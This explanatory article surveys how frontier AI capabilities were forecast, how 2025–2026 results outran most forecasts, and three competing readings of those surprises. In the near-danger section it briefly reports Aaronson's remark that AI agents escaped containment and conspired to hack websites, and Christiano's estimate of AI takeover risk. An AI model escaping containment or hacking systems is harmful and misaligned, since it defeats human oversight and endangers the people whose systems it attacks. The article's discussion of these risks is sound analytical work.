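# Frontier AI capabilities that surprised researchers, and how they changed forecasts, perceived risk and government policy

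## How AI capabilities are forecast and what counts as a surprise

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models, and researchers and professional forecasters have tried for at least a decade to predict what the next ones could do. Investors, safety researchers and governments use these predictions to decide what to prepare for and how soon. In 2025 and 2026, frontier models did several things that most forecasters had placed years or decades away, above all in mathematics, hacking and research on AI itself. To judge what those results mean, readers need to know what people had predicted and how they made those predictions.

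### Benchmarks and time horizons

Most forecasts of AI progress refer to a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks that researchers use to compare models. A well-known example is MMLU, a 2020 test of expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes how scores on MMLU rose. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, compared with roughly 90% for human experts. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and later frontier models all scored in the high 80s. MMLU had become saturated, meaning that top models scored too high for it to distinguish between them.

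Models can saturate a benchmark without mastering its subject, because test questions leak into training data and developers tune their models to widely followed tests. In one experiment that Sarma and colleagues cite, GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training.

In March 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced a different kind of measure, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates it. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It runs the model six times on every task and fits a curve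 that relates the chance of success to task length. The model's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, which was about 2 hours and 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.

This number measures how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish a task several times faster than a person. Their success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. The human testers start without knowing the project, so their times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone familiar with it.

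### Where forecasts come from

Surveys of AI researchers have the largest samples. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A forecast like this, of when AI will reach a defined level of ability, is called a timeline. The date was 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before, but it is much less reliable than it looks. Sarma and colleagues note that the same survey gave a median of 2116 for the full automation of human labour, 69 years later, although a machine that outperforms people at every task ought to be able to take over most of their jobs. The results also depend on how the answers are analysed. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that respondents supply only a few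 pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts must fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and then decide how to combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. A mass survey does show what the field believes and, when repeated, how that belief is changing. It cannot show whether the respondents forecast well, because nobody has a track record on events that have not happened.

A standing panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so a change in the answers cannot simply reflect a change in who answered. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members include AI scientists, economists and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on world events). The panel settles some vague questions by vote. For example, members estimate the chance that more than half of the panel will one day agree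 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning, roughly, AI that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The vote makes the question answerable, but members must then predict their colleagues' opinions as well as progress in AI.

Even a monthly panel can be too slow to keep up with AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel's experts had a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026. (A forecaster's median is the value they think is as likely to be exceeded as not, and a group's median is the middle answer.) Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

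Tournaments and prediction markets reward accuracy with scores or money. The best-documented tournament on AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions. The organisers scored the forecasts on 38 of these questions once the outcomes were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the median of all forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical participant, but individual participants did not beat a rule that simply extended the current trend. Participants' short-run accuracy also had no consistent relation to their views on long-run catastrophe, so accurate forecasts of next year's test scores are weak evidence that someone's forecasts about extinction are reliable.

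Prediction markets react faster than surveys, sometimes within days of a model's release. But they need questions that somebody can settle, which means narrower targets, and Sarma and colleagues argue that these probably make market timelines too early. Traders also have little reason to tie up money correcting a wrong price on a question that will be settled far in the future. Forecasts also depend on who takes part. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed an open survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. The organisers had recruited mostly through social media and a newsletter, and half of the participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

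Trend extrapolation plots a quantity over time and extends the line, so it appears not to depend on opinion. The method is attractive when growth is regular. Sarma and colleagues, for example, report that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Some forecasters also convert computing power into a date for human-level AI. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Biological Anchors" model compared training runs with the computing capacity of the human brain and produced a median date of about 2050. However, estimates of the brain's capacity differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes in such inputs shift the date by decades. Anyone can check an extrapolation against the next data point, but the method cannot anticipate a sudden speed-up or slowdown in the trend.

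Written scenarios are the forecasting method least like measurement. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, tells a detailed story that runs from the models of the day to AI that automates AI research. Sarma and colleagues recommend scenarios to governments because they can show consequences that a single date hides, much as defence planners prepare for contingencies without agreeing on how likely they are. But adding steps to a scenario makes it less likely that all of it will come true. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only about a 35% chance. This makes scenarios hard to test, since neither one wrong detail nor a broadly correct direction is strong evidence about the whole. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a partial remedy, in which the AI Futures Project recorded numerical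 forecasts for 2025 in advance, compared them with events, and invited the public to do the same for 2026.

### What counts as a surprise

An AI result counts as a capability surprise if a forecast stated earlier gave it a low probability of happening by that date. The forecast needs to have been stated because people misremember what they expected, and because a result can astonish newspaper readers even when specialists thought it likely.

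The clearest kind of surprise is a known milestone reached earlier than forecast. Participants in the 2022 tournament estimated when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and domain experts had given it 8.6%.

A score above the forecast range is harder to judge. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast for Cybench, a benchmark of professional hacking-competition tasks, was 62%, and the best model scored 82%. That is a large miss, but the median means only that forecasters thought a score above 62% was about as likely as one below. How surprising 82% was depends on how much probability they gave to scores that high.

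Some new abilities were never the subject of a forecasting question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, a kind of jump that question lists can easily miss. If nobody asked about an ability, there is no earlier probability to compare it with, so it is not a capability surprise in the sense defined above. This may be the most worrying case for safety, because nobody will have prepared for it, but it cannot be counted as a forecasting error.

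Where a probability does exist, information theory offers a convenient scale. The surprise of an event, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave it:

surprise = −log₂(p)

An event given a 50% chance carries 1 bit of surprise if it happens, one given 25% carries 2, and each further halving adds another. An event given 7% carries about 3.8 bits, which makes it nearly as unexpected as four heads in a row from a fair coin. The Olympiad result carried about 5.4 bits for the superforecasters and 3.5 for the domain experts, a gap of 1.9 bits, because the experts had given it nearly four times the probability. The scale measures only how unexpected a result was to the forecaster, so a trivial result can score higher than a dangerous one.

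A large surprise value can mislead when the event is picked out afterwards from many forecasts. Suppose forecasters consider 20 independent milestones and correctly give each a 7% chance of occurring by the end of the year. The chance that none occurs is 0.93^20, or about 23%, so the chance that at least one occurs is about 77%. Anyone who looks back over that year will probably find an event with a surprise value of 3.8 bits, even though the forecasters' probabilities were right.

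A fair test includes all 20 questions, even those on which nothing happened. Each non-event adds about 0.1 bits of surprise, so one hit and 19 non-events total 5.8 bits. Well-calibrated forecasters should expect about 7.3 bits from such a list, so a year with one "shocking" result was slightly less surprising than average. Five hits would total nearly 21 bits, and five or more would occur only about 1% of the time if the forecasters' probabilities were right.

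AI milestones are not independent, however. A better training method may raise scores in mathematics, programming and hacking within the same few months, so five surprises may reflect a single misjudgement about training. Several surprises in one year are stronger evidence of bias than one, but weaker than the simple calculation implies.

### Why a benchmark trend can mislead

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI capabilities using something like simple trend rules instead of human judgment, but found that the public record could not support this without strong extra assumptions. The paper became an audit of that record instead, covering 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions up to 12 August 2026.

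Forecasts that extrapolate from test results can go wrong when the test changes. In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with one of 228. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 models fell by 35% and 57%, GPT-5's rose by 55%, and the doubling time of the trend since 2024 shortened from 109 days to 89, although the models themselves had not changed. Costa compared seven systems that had scores on both versions and found that one doubling on the old test corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.39. The ratio of 109 to 89 is also about 1.2, so the change of test alone would produce roughly the apparent speed-up. The new suite may well be better, since it has more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer, but it is a mistake to fit a single trend line to results from both suites.

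Researchers sometimes can't tell whether a new version of a test has changed the scale. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, scores on the new test looked shifted but not stretched, while in raw percentages they looked stretched by nearly a third. Six systems are too few to settle much, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% distortion would take 23 to 31 systems measured on both versions of a test.

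Many of the measurements are also not independent of each other. Of the 71 substantive measurements in the audit, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme and share tasks, scoring and statistical choices, so an error in one is likely to affect many others. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether progress comes from larger training runs, because only seven of the 62 systems have both a published estimate of training compute and a METR horizon.

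METR's own estimates also rest on small samples. The essay *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range of lengths that mattered most in 2025, so one or two extra successes could change a model's horizon substantially. METR's first hint that progress had sped up in 2024 was based on six data points, according to the post *METR Time Horizons*, although later measurements supported it. Analysis choices also affect the estimates more as models solve more of the task suite. After METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, recent models' 50% horizons dropped by up to 20%.

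Forecasts can also go wrong because a benchmark score can follow an S-shaped curve even when ability grows at a constant rate. Suppose that a model's odds of solving a typical task start at 1 to 49 and grow sevenfold every year. Its score then goes from 2% to 12.5%, 50%, 87.5% and 98%. A forecaster who draws a straight line through the first two scores will expect 23% in the following year, when the actual score will be 50%. A forecaster who draws the line through the third and fourth scores will expect more than 100%, and may then mistake saturation of the benchmark for a slowdown in ability. Forecasters who know about the curve can still make errors. Some participants in the 2025 survey cited its steep part when forecasting SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and the median forecast of 88% was seven points too high.

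The time horizon is not capped at 100%, but METR's task suite runs out of long tasks. Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. METR (2026) had already cautioned that horizons of months or years would be hard to interpret, because its tasks are self-contained and most human projects of that length require collaboration. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at work that required judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

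People disagree about how far the curve applies to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had gathered on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Even a real trend in benchmark performance can therefore be a poor guide to how well a model will do office work.

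In the audit, Costa asks forecasters to name the exact target and test version, describe the model's tools and computing budget, show how old and new scores connect, allow for measurements that share a source, and test their method on past data. Costa does not conclude that people should stop forecasting. The audit covers a selection of 62 systems and uses only public evidence. Developers may have much denser records of their own models, so a result that surprises every outside forecaster may not have surprised the company that produced it.

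## Three views of what the surprises mean

By the autumn of 2026, few people who followed AI closely denied that it had progressed faster than most forecasts, but they disagreed about what this meant. Some concluded that people could soon lose control of AI unless its developers slowed down (the near-danger view). Others thought the results impressive but a poor guide to how fast the wider world would change (the normal-technology view). A third group, largely in and around the US government, cared less about forecasts than about what existing models could do to computer systems and encryption (the security view). These views overlap, and some people hold parts of more than one.

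### The near-danger view

Proponents of this view argue that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would progress, so their remaining forecasts are probably too slow as well. AI now does part of the research that improves AI, which proponents expect to bring systems far more capable than people even sooner. Nobody yet has a reliable way to control them, so proponents conclude that if such systems could arrive within a year or two, developers need to slow down now.

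In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. He finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress, and that AI experts did better but still expected it to be slower than it was. Mostly, only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. Anyone who assumed that what these executives predicted within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

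Todd also underestimated how fast AI would progress, partly because progress had sped up in 2024 and Todd often forecast a rate between the new trend and the older, slower one. Todd also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights than there turned out to be. If other forecasters share these habits, their dates for more powerful AI are probably too late. However, forecasters can correct such habits, and Todd reports more accurate forecasts after the end of 2025. Past underestimates therefore do not show that today's forecasts are too low.

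*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a prediction that looked wrong within two months. Cotra, the forecaster behind "Biological Anchors" who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours. It corrected this to about 12 hours in early March, with a very wide margin of error.

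Cotra's larger point in the essay is that long tasks are easier to divide than short ones. People can't easily share out a one-hour job such as fixing a failed software test, but they routinely split a month-long project among colleagues. If AI agents could reliably complete 80-hour tasks, some might manage a large project while others did the pieces, and the project's length would matter much less. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because colleagues also rely on a shared understanding of the whole project, and dividing up a six-month project properly might itself take two months. Even so, Cotra could no longer find a solid trend that ruled out full automation of AI research by the end of 2026, and gave it a 10% chance. Full automation here means that a company could dismiss its entire technical staff and lose only a quarter of its speed.

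By November the AI Futures Project thought automation was well under way. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. They forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

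Automating AI research need not lead to runaway progress, however. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes earlier automation from an intelligence explosion, in which automated research accelerates AI progress until it produces superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost everything. Better AI does more research, which produces better AI. The question is whether this loop can accelerate even without more computing power. Suppose AI improves in rounds of equal length. If each round's gain is 20% larger than the last, the gains go 1, 1.2, 1.44 and keep growing. If each gain is 20% smaller, the total never exceeds five times the first. Davidson takes METR's findings as a strong reason to expect earlier automation and a moderate reason to expect an explosion.

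Paul Christiano is the best-known advocate of the view that powerful AI is dangerous, without which short timelines would not be alarming. He helped invent the technique of training AI from human feedback, led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*), he said that developers would quite likely lose control at some point during a rapid advance to superintelligence. He thinks better grading of models' behaviour in training should help for the next few generations, but that no single existing approach has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. Much of the hope is that AI systems will solve the problem themselves while progress is accelerating.

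Christiano's case for acting immediately depends on the risk of theft. If a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety, an adversary could steal the system, or the method for building it, and continue the work. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. He estimates that fixing security would take at least a few months, possibly six to 12, and that there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. By those estimates, a company that waits for clear signs of danger before improving its security may run out of time. He therefore wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that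 few people share his view.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) makes an argument from consistency. He recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical colleagues would have agreed that people should be alarmed if AI agents escaped containment, conspired to hack websites and solved the most famous problems in mathematics. Aaronson says that these things have now happened, and he objects to people who respond by naming a new sign to wait for. The argument is hard to answer for anyone who once accepted those conditions, but it has less force against someone who never thought that a mathematical proof was a sign of danger.

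People who broadly share this view ask for different things. Lifland and colleagues want developers to pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They also think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher built in the near future. According to Kahn (2026), *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that companies could coordinate a slowdown with the help of perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Katja Grace, who led the large survey of AI researchers, argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that regulating too little would be vastly worse than regulating too much, and that a society that stopped AI development would be unlikely to leave it stopped for an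 extremely long time.

In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should shorten but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, and he wants plans that would also work if it took longer.

### The normal-technology view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, named this position in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean "unimportant". They reject the habit of treating AI as something like a separate species. Their case does not depend on AI progress stalling. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) warned that readers who had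 moved towards the position out of disappointment with GPT-5 might have misunderstood it.

The 2026 version of the argument starts with how models learn. Reinforcement learning, the training method behind many recent gains, rewards a model for good answers, and it works best when a program can judge them. A proof checker or a set of software tests can grade huge numbers of attempts with little effort. A choice of research direction is much harder to grade because it may take years to show whether it was a good one. Consistent with this argument, METR's November tests found models weaker on open-ended work. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that this did not surprise Kapoor, and that models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

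Benchmarks have a similar bias. The futurist Ramez Naam argues that evaluators who rely on automatic scoring end up with clear-cut tasks and leave out the mess of real work. Such tasks also suit training, so benchmark scores may show models at their best. Naam also found that the gap between forecasts and actual use was growing. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that AI could handle in OpenAI's own work rose much more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's chart had implied.

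In September 2026, Anthropic published a chart showing how far AI had automated the company's research tasks, and some readers took it as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. Narayanan replied that they were conflating several different things. Handing a task to AI does not mean that AI can do it unaided. Even if AI automated every task, the whole process would not be automated, and an automated process might not produce faster progress. Faster progress is also different from recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement, and even that might not cause an explosion.

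Narayanan's main evidence is software engineering. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies and teams, but they still need engineers, and they release software only moderately faster, with unclear benefits for users. A year earlier, many people had expected that this much automation would make output explode and engineers obsolete. Narayanan expects AI research to go the same way, because people will still have to do the work that is too hard to specify as a task. If that work took a fifth of a project's time before AI, the project can finish at most five times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly.

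Supporters of the near-danger view can reply that AI will take over the remaining fifth as well. Narayanan's group found that AI agents lacked creativity and judgement in open-ended research, but Narayanan doesn't rely on this finding because developers might soon overcome those limits. Narayanan thinks the deeper problem is that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. Research groups may optimise for the wrong thing because output is easy to see, whereas real progress becomes clear only in retrospect. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and arrives at similar ideas.

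Effects on the rest of the world take longer still, because people have to turn an invention into useful products and then change how they work. Narayanan (2026) argued in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. On this point the record favours the normal-technology view. Even Todd, who thinks nearly everyone underestimated AI, had expected little effect on economic output and employment by now, and found little. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, in the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), describes people adopting AI in a way so ordinary that it is almost boring.

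Some sceptics made the much riskier claim that AI would not achieve the results at all. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the kind of advance in mathematics that followed in 2026. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. That judgement was wrong, but it is only weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's position, which allows for spectacular results in mathematics.

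Narayanan says their framework holds unless some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He doubts that even this would necessarily produce superintelligence, because many of the obstacles lie outside the laboratory. But he also thinks a fully closed loop of self-improvement could end effective human control, and he would rather have governments regulate that process than limit computing power. In his view, people don't need to approve every task as long as they have enough chances to check and redirect the work.

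Naam asks AI companies to be more open. OpenAI has published detailed data on how its staff use AI, and Google has begun to follow, but Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from METR's report. Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. Naam's own case is weaker because it uses little or no Anthropic data, so Naam cannot easily rule out that Anthropic is well ahead of its rivals.

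### The security view

The security view does not depend on when superintelligence will arrive. A model that finds a weakness in widely used encryption is dangerous immediately, whether full automation of AI research is one year away or 40. Officials have expressed this view mainly through warnings and appointments, so this account of their reasoning is partly a reconstruction.

This view begins with the claim that some abilities are dangerous whatever the model's own aims. Encryption protects messages, payments and government records, and anyone who obtains a method of breaking it can use that method. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and helps to protect the US government's most sensitive networks. On 2 December 2026 it warned that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use, as PBS News reported in *Tech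 companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Three days later, according to Raw Story's *'Take this seriously'* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI revealed that their unreleased models had found the weaknesses.

The second step is that information about such a weakness is itself dangerous. Scientists normally publish a method so that others can check it, but publishing this one could help attackers. If a company keeps the method secret, someone outside the company still has to check the claim and decide whom to warn. An intelligence agency has specialists who can check it and established ways of keeping the details secret.

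Organisations also need time to replace their encryption. A hospital might need four years to change its systems and have to keep each record confidential for ten. An attacker can copy encrypted records now and store them until there is a way to read them. Records that the hospital encrypts with the old method in the fourth year must stay unreadable until year 14, so a break before then would expose some of them. Early notice from AI companies is therefore valuable even when nobody can yet carry out an attack.

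These premises imply that the security services should see dangerous abilities early, preferably before a model's release. It is less clear how much else they should control. In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reports that the job covers broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. The case for letting intelligence officials examine a model that can weaken encryption does not automatically justify letting them lead policy on jobs or consumer products.

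The institutions involved also differ over secrecy. Clayton's task force has a fairly open remit, at least on paper. It is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The NSA gave its December warning in public, and hours later major technology firms jointly urged companies to adopt new encryption standards, according to PBS News's *Tech companies issue warning on AI threats to encryption and cybersecurity* (2026). But Jim VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) describes the same agency working out of public view to slow AI down, and compares this in some ways to a secret system of regulation.

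Keeping a codebreaking method secret is fairly easy to defend, since disclosure would help attackers, but it is harder to justify keeping the rules for AI companies secret. Outsiders can't tell whether officials are treating rival companies alike. They also can't tell whether the agency wants a weakness repaired or exploited, which is a natural worry because the agency both makes and breaks codes.

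The companies publicly describe their cooperation with government as voluntary. Anthropic, for example, said it had shared its research with the US government, according to ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026). Voluntary reporting is quick and needs no new law, but it depends on companies choosing to report findings that may delay their own products. A legal duty would also cover reluctant companies, though legislators would have to define which findings must be reported and who may see them. VandeHei's comparison with regulation suggests a third arrangement, in which officials pressure companies without publishing rules. This might work faster than legislation, but a company would have little basis for challenging a decision, and the public would have no standard for judging it.

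Like proponents of the security view, Christiano wants laboratories to guard their models and methods against theft, and he considers their current weak security bad for US national security. But he also fears that developers will lose control of AI inside a well-guarded laboratory, a problem that stronger protection against theft and secret briefings would not solve.

### Where the views part

How much the surprises should change anyone's mind depends first on how large the forecasting errors were. The near-danger view is justified only if forecasts erred mostly in one direction across many questions, not just in a few famous cases. Supporters of the normal-technology view can accept that forecasts of test scores were far off, as long as forecasts of economic effects held up. The security view hardly depends on the forecasting record, although a government that expected a codebreaking model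 in 2040 will have prepared less for one in 2026.

A second dispute is whether the new abilities work outside tests. People often confuse this with whether an answer is easy to check. A proof of an open mathematical problem is a real achievement, and a program can verify it. An exploit, a working method of using a software flaw to break into a system, is also easy to check because it either gets into the system or fails. So even if AI's gains are mostly in checkable tasks, as the normal-technology view maintains, hacking and codebreaking are among the areas where large gains are most likely, which makes that view less reassuring about computer security than about office work.

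AI research lies somewhere in between, because a program can measure whether a change to a model improves its scores, but choosing which changes to try takes judgement. This is one reason people read the evidence of acceleration so differently. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relies heavily on the fact that METR found no bottlenecks that would stop AI progress from accelerating further. Narayanan expects human work to become the bottleneck. Outsiders would need detailed records from inside the companies to decide between these views, and some of METR's evidence remains redacted.

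The disagreement about acceleration can be smaller than it sounds. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a more sceptical researcher, gave about 20%. Erdil's odds are about 1 to 4, so he would move to about 50% if he saw evidence four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it is not. Both thought even 20% was high enough to require a serious plan.

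In the near-danger view, surprises are worrying because if AI arrives earlier than expected, the methods for controlling it may not be ready. That matters only if AI would be hard to control. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how well future AI systems would treat people, and about how reassuring it is that current ones mostly seem nice. In the security view, harm can come from the people using AI, so a well-behaved model is less reassuring.

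The last dispute concerns governments. Grace's argument that over-regulation is the less harmful mistake rests on the assumption that a clumsy response would mostly slow AI down. But a response can also concentrate power, hide evidence that other people need to judge the risk, or make other measures harder. For example, officials who fear theft have reason to treat China as an adversary, but many supporters of a pause want an international agreement that would probably have to include China. Kokotajlo and Erdil both concluded that if a global treaty is necessary, the United States should stop antagonising China.

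## How far the forecasts missed

Most scored forecasts of AI abilities made since 2022 predicted slower progress than occurred, but the size of the error varied widely. Some benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, while the median answer in one survey put a mathematical milestone 28 years too late. Forecasters also badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Their forecasts about employment, politics and public opinion were either more accurate or predicted too much change too soon. The record therefore supports the near-danger view of what models can do much more strongly than its view of how quickly the rest of the world changes.

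Forecasters made the same mistake before the current models existed. In a 2021 contest organised by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, forecasters expected the best model to score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by mid-2022. It scored about 50%. Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter where Ajeya Cotra publishes forecasts, later concluded that progress in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. Older forecasts look better. In a 2016 survey, 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their answers about right overall.

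The table lists forecasts that someone has since checked against events. Epoch AI reviewed the 2025 survey of 421 people. The AI Futures Project scored its own *AI 2027* scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the small website AI Forecast Ledger, tracks predictions by prominent people. Todd and the Forecasting Research Institute supply most of the rest. "Revenue" means annualised revenue, one month's revenue times 12.

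| Forecasters | Date made | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (over 1,000) | December 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054 | September 2026 | 28 years too slow | Todd |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 2022 | 7.2% chance of the MMLU score that models reached | Happened | 3.8 bits of surprise | Forecasting Research Institute |
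| Domain experts, 2022 tournament | 2022 | 25% chance of the same score | Happened | 2 bits of surprise | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 2025 survey | Around the end of 2024 | Cybench: 62% | 82% | 20 points too low | Epoch AI |
| 2025 survey | Around the end of 2024 | OSWorld: 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low | Epoch AI |
| 2025 survey | Around the end of 2024 | SWE-bench Verified: 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high | Epoch AI |
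| 2025 survey | Around the end of 2024 | RE-Bench: 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost none | Epoch AI |
| 2025 survey | Around the end of 2024 | Revenue of three AI companies: $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low by about half | Epoch AI |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 80% time horizon at the end of 2026: 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Nearly reached seven months early | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP public | April–May 2026 | The same: 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Passed seven months early | Forecasting Research Institute |
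| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025: 85% | 74.5% | 10 points too high | AI Futures Project |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Top AI company's revenue in September 2026: $38 billion | About $65 billion | Too low by about 40% | Todd |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | January 2025 | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Not by the end of 2025 | Too early | AI Forecast Ledger |

People are more likely to revisit a forecast that failed badly, so these rows aren't a random sample. Several also reflect the same improvements in training, so counting them as separate errors would exaggerate the evidence that forecasters are biased.

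### The 2025 survey

The people who answered this survey did not, as a group, overestimate AI's progress, though they were at least as likely as any group to do so. Three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Most had some experience of AI, usually five years or less.

The median forecast was almost exact on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, and on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. It was too low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. These two errors differ more in percentage points than in odds. On OSWorld, the forecast implied odds of 1.5 to 1 that the best model would solve a given task, and the actual odds were about 2.6 to 1. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast implied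 odds of 7.3 to 1, and the actual odds were 4.2 to 1. Each forecast was off by a factor of about 1.7 or 1.8. The forecast for Cybench, the hacking test, was off by a factor of 2.8 and was the only large miss, whether measured in percentage points or odds.

Epoch AI read forecasters' few dozen written explanations and found two likely causes of the Cybench error. Some forecasters reasoned that professional hacking tasks sounded hard, instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that does well on a hacking test attracts scrutiny. This second mistake would have led to a low forecast even from someone who judged the models correctly.

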